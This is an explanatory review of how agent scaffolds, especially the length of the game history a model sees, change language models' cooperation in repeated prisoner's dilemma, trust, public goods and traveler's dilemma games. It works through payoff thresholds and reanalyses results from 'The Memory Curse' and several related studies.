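# How memory, reflection and tools change the strategic behavior of a language model

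## What is a scaffold, and how can its effect on strategy be measured?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that stays the same while people use the model. Developers now use these models to build agents that write software, negotiate or play games over many steps. An agent also needs a scaffold, the surrounding code that assembles the text the model reads, keeps records, and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. Since about 2023, researchers have been running language models through the standard games of game theory to see when they cooperate and how they react to betrayal. The results depend on the scaffold as well as the weights.

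Many recent authors write "harness" instead of "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, found no settled definition of "harness". They report that some authors use "scaffold" for what programmers assemble before a run, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the code that then executes it. In practice the code rebuilds the prompt during the run, so the distinction breaks down. For experiments, it is more useful to define a scaffold broadly, as everything around the weights that turns a model into an agent, including prompts, memory, reflection steps, modules and tools. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also counts the choice of underlying model as part of the harness, which is too broad for comparing scaffolds because the model has to stay constant. A fixed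 model is one set of trained weights, unchanged across conditions. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) produces a different model, even if the adjustment is small.

### Where the memory is

A model keeps nothing between calls, and appears to remember a conversation only because the program sends it again. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) reports that on every call, a typical coding assistant sends the system prompt, the tool definitions and the whole conversation so far, and the model processes all of it from scratch.

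The usual word for this, "stateless", is misleading if taken too far. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that the weights are also a kind of memory, a frozen and lossy compression of the training data, and that many products keep logs or user profiles outside the model and copy parts of them into later prompts. So a model may well "know" the prisoner's dilemma from its training, but it can learn what this particular opponent did a minute ago only from the prompt.

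An experimenter has unusual control over what a model remembers, because the model's only record of earlier events is what its prompt contains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), every call was independent and the provider's own memory features were off. The "memory condition" added each simulated participant's earlier trials to its prompts. Memory in repeated games works the same way. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a prompt with a slot for past results, which their code fills with lines like `R1: You=A0, P2=A1 → 2.0`. This line means that in round 1 the model cooperated, player 2 defected, and the model earned two points. If the code left that line out, the model would have no record of the defection.

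### Four things a scaffold can add

The simplest addition is memory of the current game. Here `k` is the history window, the number of past rounds the model sees when it chooses:

```
move = model(rules + last_k_rounds(record, k) + "Choose A0 or A1.")
```

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a record of play by appending each round's choices and scores to the next prompt for ten rounds. With persistent memory, the agent keeps such a record from one encounter to the next, and may carry it into games with a new partner.

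Reflection takes an extra call, in which the model writes an assessment that the scaffold feeds back to it later:

```
notes = model(record + "What went wrong, and what should change next time?")
```

Reflexion, a method from 2023, stores verbal feedback as notes for later attempts, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Harness*. The model writes these notes itself, unlike a history window, so they can contain a wrong interpretation of a correct record. They also differ from chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before an answer and loses after the move unless the scaffold saves it.

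An opponent-modeling module makes the model commit itself about the other player before it acts. Akata and colleagues tried about the simplest version possible, a request for a prediction followed by a request for a move:

```
guess = model(record + "What will the other player do next?")
move = model(record + guess + "Now choose.")
```

More elaborate modules have the model state a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, check it against later rounds and revise it.

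Tools, finally, let the model hand part of the job to ordinary software, such as a calculator, a random-number generator or a program that solves games. The model can only write text, so the scaffold has to recognize the request, run it and paste in the answer:

```
if reply requests calc("5 + 0.9/(1-0.9)"): prompt = prompt + "Result: 14"
```

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on cooperation use one game or a close relative of it. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and earn points as follows (the row player's points come first):

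| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the common values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* takes from Robert Axelrod's 1984 work. A player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is nevertheless the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

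Repetition changes this, because a player can now respond to the other's earlier moves. A strategy becomes a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects forever. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat is forgiving, meaning it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does.

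Suppose that after every round another one follows with probability p, and that the other player uses grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

A player who defects now earns 5 once. From then on the other player defects, the best reply is to defect too, and each further round brings 1 point, which gives 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good when

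3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying through by (1 − p) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so

p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for cheating a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. Against grim trigger at p = 0.9, a player expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At p = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so grim trigger can no longer sustain cooperation. Liu and colleagues use payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, which give the same threshold of 0.5, and tell their models that the game continues with probability 0.99.

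Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any p. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers of experiments with people and found that by the seventh repeated game about 49% cooperated in the opening round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14% where it could not. Part of the reason people defect above the threshold is doubt about the other player. If the other is equally likely to be playing grim trigger or always defecting, the threshold for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This doubt matters much less in very long games. With the payoffs of Liu and colleagues and p = 0.99, a player choosing between the same two strategies should cooperate if there is at least about a 1% chance that the other plays grim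 trigger, so it is hard to explain a model's defection there as mere caution.

A cooperation rate (the share of moves that are cooperative) is also hard to interpret without knowing how the game ends. Akata and colleagues' models played exactly ten rounds. When both players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in round ten, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Constant defection is therefore the equilibrium of that game, but in an open-ended game it gives up the gains from cooperation.

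### How much history a strategy needs

Tit-for-tat needs one visible round, since it depends only on the other player's last move. Grim trigger can also work with one visible round if the record shows both players' moves. The player cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Once the other player defects, the grim player defects in the next round, and its own defection then appears in each new record, so it keeps defecting.

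A player that sees no past rounds can use neither strategy, because its move cannot depend on what the other player did, so it cannot punish defection or reward cooperation. If neither player sees any history, defecting gains points in every round without lowering later payoffs, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium even at p = 0.99. Going from a window of zero to a window of one therefore changes the incentives.

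Lengthening the window from one visible round to eighty does not weaken the incentive to cooperate. A player who sees eighty rounds can still do anything it could do with one, by ignoring the other seventy-nine. The older rounds also don't help it respond to a partner who uses tit-for-tat or the one-round version of grim trigger, because that partner's next move depends only on the last round. Two players who sustained cooperation with a short window are therefore still in equilibrium with a long one, for the same payoffs and the same p. So if cooperation falls as the window grows, as it did in most of the settings that Liu and colleagues tried, changed incentives cannot be the reason. A longer window does add strategies, such as punishing in proportion to a partner's whole record, and a pair might settle into a worse equilibrium that uses them. But that would be a result of how the models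 respond to a longer text, which is the effect under study.

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a generally cooperative player may still defect now and then. When two players both use tit-for-tat, one such defection sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game with occasional errors, they average 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. A more generous version of tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for how many to forgive gives one in three for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, although the figure stated in the entry is 25%.

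### Mixed strategies and exploitability

Forgiving a defection with probability one third is a simple example of deliberate randomness. A mixed strategy chooses among moves with set probabilities, and some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who spots the pattern, and the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time.

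Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. Exploitation means earning more by adjusting to a weakness in the other player's strategy, as the opponent does by noticing the surplus of rocks and switching to paper. A strategy's exploitability is the most that a well-informed opponent could gain against it, here 0.25, whether or not anyone does. Exploiting others is risky, because a player who always plays paper loses a full point a round to an opponent who plays scissors. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move a third of the time, has an exploitability of zero, but on average it also gains nothing from a weak opponent.

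The idea also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, though less precisely, because one player's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. A player who always cooperates has a perfect cooperation rate but lets any defector score 5 points a round.

### Changing one component

The basic experiment follows from all this. Take one model and one game, run them under two scaffolds that differ in a single component, and compare the behavior. Zhang and colleagues set out the logic for coding agents: as long as the model and the method of scoring stay the same, changes in the outcomes come from the harness. In a game the opponent has to stay the same too. If C stands for the cooperation rate of model M with scaffold h against opponent o, then

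scaffold sensitivity = C(M, h₂, o) − C(M, h₁, o),

and one can put points earned, forgiveness or exploitability in place of C.

It is hard to change a scaffold while keeping everything else equal. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% inside one harness and 12% inside another, but the two harnesses are finished products that differ in dozens of ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Even changing a single component tends to change other things. A longer history window makes the prompt longer, so testing whether the content matters requires a comparison at the same prompt length. Reflection adds calls and therefore computation. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* also tells the model how many rounds it can see, so that sentence changes along with the window. Chance also affects the results. An early slip can change the course of a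 whole game, so a single run under each scaffold proves very little. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times, which is still not many.

The model's training can also complicate the measurement. Developers sometimes train a model together with a particular harness, as Gertler and colleagues note, and such a model may do better with that harness. Its weights are fixed during the experiment, but training with a scaffold may already have shaped them.

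The choice of opponent can reverse a result. In many studies the model plays a copy of itself; in others it plays a script, a few lines of code that follow a fixed rule. Suppose that some new component turns a model from a tit-for-tat player into one that always defects. Leaving out the opening round, the points per round look like this:

| The model's strategy | Against a copy | Against a script that always cooperates | Against a script that always defects |
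|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

An experimenter who pairs the model with a copy of itself reports that the component lowered the model's score by two points a round. One who uses the cooperative script reports a gain of two points, and one who uses the defecting script finds no difference. All three results are correct because the component's effect depends on the opponent. Older work on hand-written strategies also found that performance depends on the opponents. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments in the early 1980s, but finished fourteenth of fifty in the closest of several re-creations two decades later.

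When a model plays against a copy of itself, adding the component changes both players at once. If each becomes slightly quicker to retaliate, each also meets more retaliation, so a small shift in tendency can cause a large drop in the cooperation rate. Giving the component to only one copy separates the change in a player's own behavior from the change in its opponent's. Liu and colleagues did this in part of their study by pairing short-window agents with long-window ones.

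An opponent that follows a fixed script doesn't react to the model's moves, and the experimenter can choose how it provokes the model. Akata and colleagues wrote a script that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round, which directly tests whether the model forgives. When two copies of a cooperative model play each other, the first defection may come at any time or never, so the game may not test forgiveness.

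## Does showing a model more of the past make it more or less cooperative?

*The Memory Curse*, from May 2026, is the most extensive test of the history window. Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Mistral-7B. All were well behind the leading models of 2026. Each model played copies of itself in four games, with history windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, and wrote out its reasoning before every move.

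A game could last up to 500 rounds, and the prompt put the chance of another round at 99% each time. The games seem to have run to the limit, because Liu and colleagues report 378,000 reasoning traces, exactly what 756 games of 500 rounds would produce at one per round. If the 99% chance had decided when games stopped, the average game would have lasted about 100 rounds, and the 80-round window would barely have filled before the end.

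The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. A player scores the most by claiming one point less than the other, and if both keep reasoning this way, they end up claiming 2. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point it puts in. In the trust game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one of the two players can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets nothing.

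Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, and 0.625 in the trust game. A 0.99 chance is well above all four thresholds.

### How cooperation changed with the window

The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over three runs, for six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

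| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
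| Mistral-7B, trust | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust | 5.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 |

The first four rows show the typical pattern. With no history (a window of 0), the models mostly defect, as expected of players who can neither reward nor punish. Cooperation then rises sharply, peaks at a window of five rounds or fewer, and falls as the window grows. Defection at window 0 is clearest in the public goods and trust games, where every model except Mistral-7B cooperated less than 12% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation at window 0 ranged from 2.7% for Gemma-3-12B to 81.7% for Mistral-7B, so some models cooperated often even without a strategic reason to.

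A single visible round raised cooperation in 24 of the 28 settings. In the prisoner's dilemma it brought every model to 99% or more.

Cooperation often starts to fall while the history window is still short. Liu and colleagues highlight GPT-OSS-20B's drop in the prisoner's dilemma from 92.1% cooperation with a window of two rounds to 20.6% with a window of 80, but most of that drop happens between windows of three and five rounds. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game halved when the window went from one round to two.

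A low cooperation rate can also overstate how much players lose. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues count only the highest claim, 5, as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% at window 2 to 8.0% at window 80, but it still earned 3.97 points a round, nearly twice the 2 points that mutual defection pays. The copies had mostly settled on claiming 4, which pays about that much when both players do it. GPT-OSS-20B's earnings fell almost to the mutual defection payoff, at 2.17 points a round at window 80.

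### What counts as a decline

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 settings. They count a setting among the 18, which they call "memory cursed", if cooperation was below 95% at one or more window lengths. They call the other ten "memory immune".

The cooperation rates in the paper's appendix do not quite fit that rule. At window 0, only one of the ten immune settings reaches 95% (Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma, at 96.0%). At window 1, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated just 0.4% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, which is also on the immune list. From window 2 upward, nine of the ten settings meet the cutoff. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, which falls below 95% at windows 3, 5 and 10.

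Still, cooperation was lower at window 80 than at window 2 in all 18 "cursed" settings. The 19th decline was in a setting on the immune list, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's public goods game, where cooperation fell from 99.2% to 97.9%. In the same model's trust game, it ended slightly higher. Among the 18, the drop ranged from 3.0 to 85.4 percentage points, with a median of about 39, and sixteen settings lost at least ten points. The smallest drop was Mistral-7B's in the trust game, where cooperation stayed nearly flat across windows.

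The appendix also describes the decay as monotonic, which it often isn't. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 78.4% of the time at window 5, 100% at window 10 and 66.6% at window 20. With three runs per setting, some of this must be chance, and the overall pattern is much more reliable than any single average. At window 40, the same model's average was 34.2% with a standard deviation of 46.6, which is only possible if it mostly cooperated in one run and mostly defected in the other two. The appendix also gives two different averages for GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game at window 80, 5.2% in the main sweep and 21.2% in the part of the study that mixed window lengths.

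Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma once they could see any history, and longer histories did not change this. But because these games had almost no defections, we can't tell from them whether a long window makes those models slower to forgive.

### One long memory among short ones

In their main sweep, Liu and colleagues lengthened every player's window together. They also paired a copy of a model with a two-round window against a copy with an 80-round window. In the trust game, the long-window copy cooperated less in all five models they tried. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 4.2% of the time with the long window and 32.3% with the short one, and Mistral-7B cooperated 30.5% and 40.7% of the time. The short-window copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B also cooperated less than when two short-window copies played each other (45.2%), presumably because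 its partner kept defecting.

In these pairings, the short-window copy was player 1 and the long-window copy was player 2. The two roles have different payoffs in the trust game, so some of the gap may come from the role.

The three-player public goods game avoids this problem because all the players have the same payoffs. There, one copy with a two-round window played with two copies that saw 80 rounds:

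| Model | Short-window copy (%) | Long-window copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The effect of a player's own memory window is large in two models, small in one and absent in two. Liu and colleagues write that a single long-memory player draws the others into a cycle of punishment, but Llama-4-Scout-17B doesn't fit that account. Its groups that mixed short and long windows cooperated about 89% of the time, compared with 82.6% for groups with only short windows and 45.8% for groups with only long ones.

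### A population that can move around

A second 2026 study, *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki), found a much faster collapse with a different kind of model. It placed 100 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a two-dimensional map. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, then played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a fixed radius. Closer neighbors counted for more. Each agent was told to maximize its cumulative payoff.

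An agent's prompt listed its current neighbors and up to three of its most recent encounters with each, which is a different kind of record from the one in *The Memory Curse*. In the main experiment, every agent also received scores for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, drawn at random around an average human level. In a second version, Hishiki and colleagues left these scores out.

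| Past encounters shown per neighbor | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Agents with personalities started out scattered. Those with no recorded history gathered into a large, stable cooperative cluster. Those with one recorded encounter repeatedly formed clusters that then broke up. Those with three dispersed into isolated defectors, with an average of 2.5 neighbors instead of 17.6.

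Cooperation declined far more gently in the version without personalities. Hishiki and colleagues describe it as broadly maintained, which is fair for one or two recorded encounters, but with three it was nearly half of its level with none. They did not test longer records, so cooperation in the population might have collapsed with slightly longer ones.

Hishiki and colleagues found high cooperation with zero memory, while most models in *The Memory Curse* defected at window 0. These results are compatible because "zero" means different things in the two studies. Hishiki and colleagues removed the list of past encounters, but their prompt still showed whether each neighbor was currently cooperating or defecting. That is the neighbor's latest move, which is all that tit-for-tat requires. Their zero-memory agents are therefore closer to the players with a one-round window in *The Memory Curse*.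 Both studies find high cooperation at that point and less as the record grows.

Even after that correction, the fall from 89.9% to 26.0% is much steeper than any in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma results, where showing two past rounds instead of one lowered cooperation by seven points in the worst-affected model. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the spatial game for several reasons. Agents choose one move for all their neighbors, so they can't punish a defector without also defecting against the cooperators around them. The simulation also flips 3% of moves at random, so an agent with 17.6 neighbors, all trying to cooperate, would see at least one accidental defection in about 40% of steps. By contrast, two copies of a model in an ordinary repeated game may go hundreds of rounds without seeing a defection.

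The personality scores presumably add defections. The prompt asked each agent to justify its choice in terms of its personality and past interactions, and in Hishiki and colleagues' example, an agent cites its high neuroticism as a reason to defect. Agreeable agents cooperated more (the correlation was 0.55 when one encounter was recorded). The paper now reports results for only one model, because the revised version omits earlier results for a small Gemma model until the researchers can validate them.

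### Older models against fixed opponents

Earlier work on the window used scripted opponents, and at least one model showed the opposite effect. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round prisoner's dilemma games, repeating each game 100 times. To choose a window, they set the models against a script that always defects. A player that has recognized such an opponent should defect as well, since cooperating only raises the opponent's score.

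Against an opponent that never cooperated, Llama 2 learned to defect within about five to ten rounds. When its prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end. With the full history, it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. Fontana and colleagues suggest two causes: a general preference for positive-sounding options and a limited ability to draw useful conclusions from a long prompt. Window length did not change the behavior of Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 took much longer to settle on defection.

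They also tested whether the models could read the record by asking questions at each round of a set of separate games, such as what a player had done in round 5 or what its current total was. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, but Llama 2 did badly on totals until the researchers added running scores to the prompt. Because of those scores, even the ten-round version included a little information about the rest of the game.

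The best-known result about forgiveness comes from Akata and colleagues (2023), who did not vary how much of the past the model saw. They had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the complete record of earlier rounds, against a script that defects in the first round and then always cooperates. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. The result held when they changed the order and names of the options, and when they replaced points with dollars or coins.

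GPT-4's continued defection may not be a grudge, because defection is also the most profitable reply to a script that goes on cooperating whatever happens. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly how the script would behave, it defected in all ten rounds, including the first. When they told it only that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3. That one sentence in the prompt restored forgiveness without shortening the record GPT-4 could see. The study therefore offers no evidence that a long window causes unforgiving play. GPT-4 might have been just as unforgiving with only the latest round in view, since grim trigger needs no more than that.

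### Why the results point in different directions

The disagreement is older than language models. Hishiki and colleagues list studies of agents that follow fixed rules. In some, longer memory supported cooperation, and in others it trapped players in mutual punishment. In a third group, whether it helped or hurt depended on the temptation to defect, the type of dilemma or the structure of the population. For language models, four differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement.

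Whether a longer history appears to raise or lower cooperation depends on the starting window. In the figures of Liu and colleagues, cooperation was higher at window 80 than at window 0 in 23 of the 28 settings, though sometimes only by a point or less. From window 2 to window 80, however, it fell in 19 settings. Both comparisons are correct, but the first largely shows whether reciprocity is possible at all, while the second shows what happens once it already is.

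A longer record made Llama 2 more cooperative and most of the models in *The Memory Curse* less so, but in both cases it made them earn less. Llama 2 gave points away to a script that did not respond to its cooperation, while the models in *The Memory Curse* played copies of themselves and lost the gains of mutual cooperation. A cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether a model played well, because cooperation is a good reply to a reciprocating partner and a bad one to an unconditional defector. Self-play can also mislead, because a model that drifts back to cooperation whatever its opponent does might look unharmed by a longer record when it plays a copy that does the same.

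The effect of the window depends on the game. Five of the ten immune settings were in the prisoner's dilemma, and only one was in the trust game. At window 80, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma but 7.3% of the time in the trust game. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation collapsed in the trust game but was immune in the other three. The prisoner's dilemma is the game researchers use most, and the window matters least there for these models.

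Cooperation also depends on the model. In the trust game, with the same prompt and payoffs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 98.3% of the time at window 80 and Llama-4-Scout-17B 2.2%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A model that cooperates 1.5% of the time can hardly become less cooperative when shown more of the past, and a result for Gemini 2.0 Flash may not hold for a later Gemini.

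There are other differences that these studies don't isolate. For example, the models in the main sweep of *The Memory Curse* reasoned at some length before each move, which affects how strongly the record influences them.

### Recent frontier models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the newest models in any of these window tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Tewolde and colleagues matched every model with every other as well as with itself. Their four games have the same structure as those in *The Memory Curse*.

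The newer models nearly always defected when they played each game only once, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This agrees with what the open-weight models tended to do at window 0. When Tewolde and colleagues had the same two or three players repeat a game, with a three-round window and an 80% chance of another round, the models recovered on average 59% of the difference between the payoffs for universal defection and full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the window to two or four rounds, or varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90%, made no real difference to how well the models cooperated.

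The test was too weak to show whether frontier models have escaped the curse. A game with an 80% chance of continuing lasts five rounds on average. A player sees the same history with a window of two rounds as with a window of four until round 4, and only about half of the games (0.8³ ≈ 51%) get that far. The test also compared only windows of two, three and four rounds, which might have missed most of the decline even in GPT-OSS-20B, the worst case in the prisoner's dilemma. That model still cooperated 84.9% of the time with a window of three rounds, and its steepest drop came between three and five. Five of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested showed no decline in this game even at 80 rounds.

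Tewolde and colleagues found somewhat more cooperation with shorter windows when players met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. For two players who stay together, nobody appears to have published a sweep with enough rounds to fill an 80-round window using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or anything newer.

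## Is it the length of the record, its content, or the reasoning about it?

When Liu and colleagues lengthened the history window from two rounds to 80, each model's prompt became longer, contained more old defections and gave the model more to reason about. In further experiments to separate the effects of these changes, they falsified the record, gave the players different windows, removed the written reasoning and retrained one model.

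### How one defection can last

A hypothetical example shows how the window could affect play. Players A and B see the same record, and each defects if their moves differed in any visible round and otherwise cooperates. With a one-round window, this is the well-known strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". After nine cooperative rounds, A defects by accident.

| Round | Two-round window | 80-round window |
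|---|---|---|
| 10 | A defects, B cooperates | A defects, B cooperates |
| 11 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 12 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 13 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| 14–90 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| 91 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

With the short window, the accident drops out of view after round 12. The two rounds of mutual defection don't count against either player, because both made the same move, so cooperation returns. At the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player loses 4 points over those two rounds. With the long window, the accident stays visible for 80 rounds, and each player loses 160 points under the same rule. If B tries to make peace by cooperating in round 50 while A is still defecting, their moves differ again and the 80 rounds start over.

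Suppose each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time. Their moves then differ in about 2% of rounds (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198). The players try to cooperate only if their moves matched in all of the last k rounds. The probability of this is 0.9802^k, which is 96% for a window of two rounds and 20% for a window of 80.

The result depends on the player's rule as well as the length of the window. A longer window makes no difference to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. A player who defects only when more than a tenth of the partner's visible moves were defections would punish a single defection in a window of two rounds but overlook it in a window of 80. A long window does damage when the player gives an old defection as much weight as a recent one.

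Liu and colleagues think something similar happens to the models, with a stray defection provoking retaliation that then stays in the prompt for many rounds. In their examples from the trust game, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperation in round 3, with a two-round window, to break a run of defections. In round 256, with an 80-round window, it wrote that the other player always defected and that it would keep taking the steady 4 points. The researchers chose these examples, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

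### Replacing the record

In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points each. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the ordinary two-round window from the main sweep for comparison.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 2 real, 78 invented | 20 real, 60 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | 80 real |
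|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 24.8 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 53.8 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with 80 real ones, so a long prompt is not enough by itself to stop cooperation. They also cooperated more than with a plain two-round window, by about 8 points for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B and by 33 to 47 points for the others. Hiding the old defections would presumably have brought cooperation back only to about the two-round level, so the rest of the gain probably came from the false evidence that the partner had cooperated 78 times in a row.

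Anyone who uses a partner's record to decide whether to trust them would respond to its content, and would be right to if the record were true. Liu and colleagues call the models' response to this content a "behavioral susceptibility". The experiment shows that the models use the older rounds, but not that they use them badly.

A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, is a cleaner test because it compares two invented records. In one, both players always made the highest claim. The other followed the mix of claims in the original games, but with 3 changed to 2 and 4 changed to 5. With two real rounds and 78 invented ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. For Mistral-7B the rates were 52.4% and 28.8%. The two Llama models cooperated about 100% of the time with both, which Liu and colleagues present as a sign of their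 immunity. But those models had almost always made the highest claim in the original games. If their mixed records came from their own play, the records contained hardly any defections, and the result is weak evidence of immunity.

Neither version replaces the old rounds with neutral text, which would show whether length has an effect of its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran that kind of control for ordinary tasks such as coding and math on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.069 on average in a subset of 264 conversations. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply,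 the gain was 0.068. The harm therefore came from the content of the old replies, and their length made almost no difference. These conversations had only a handful of turns, so the result may not extend to a log of 80 rounds.

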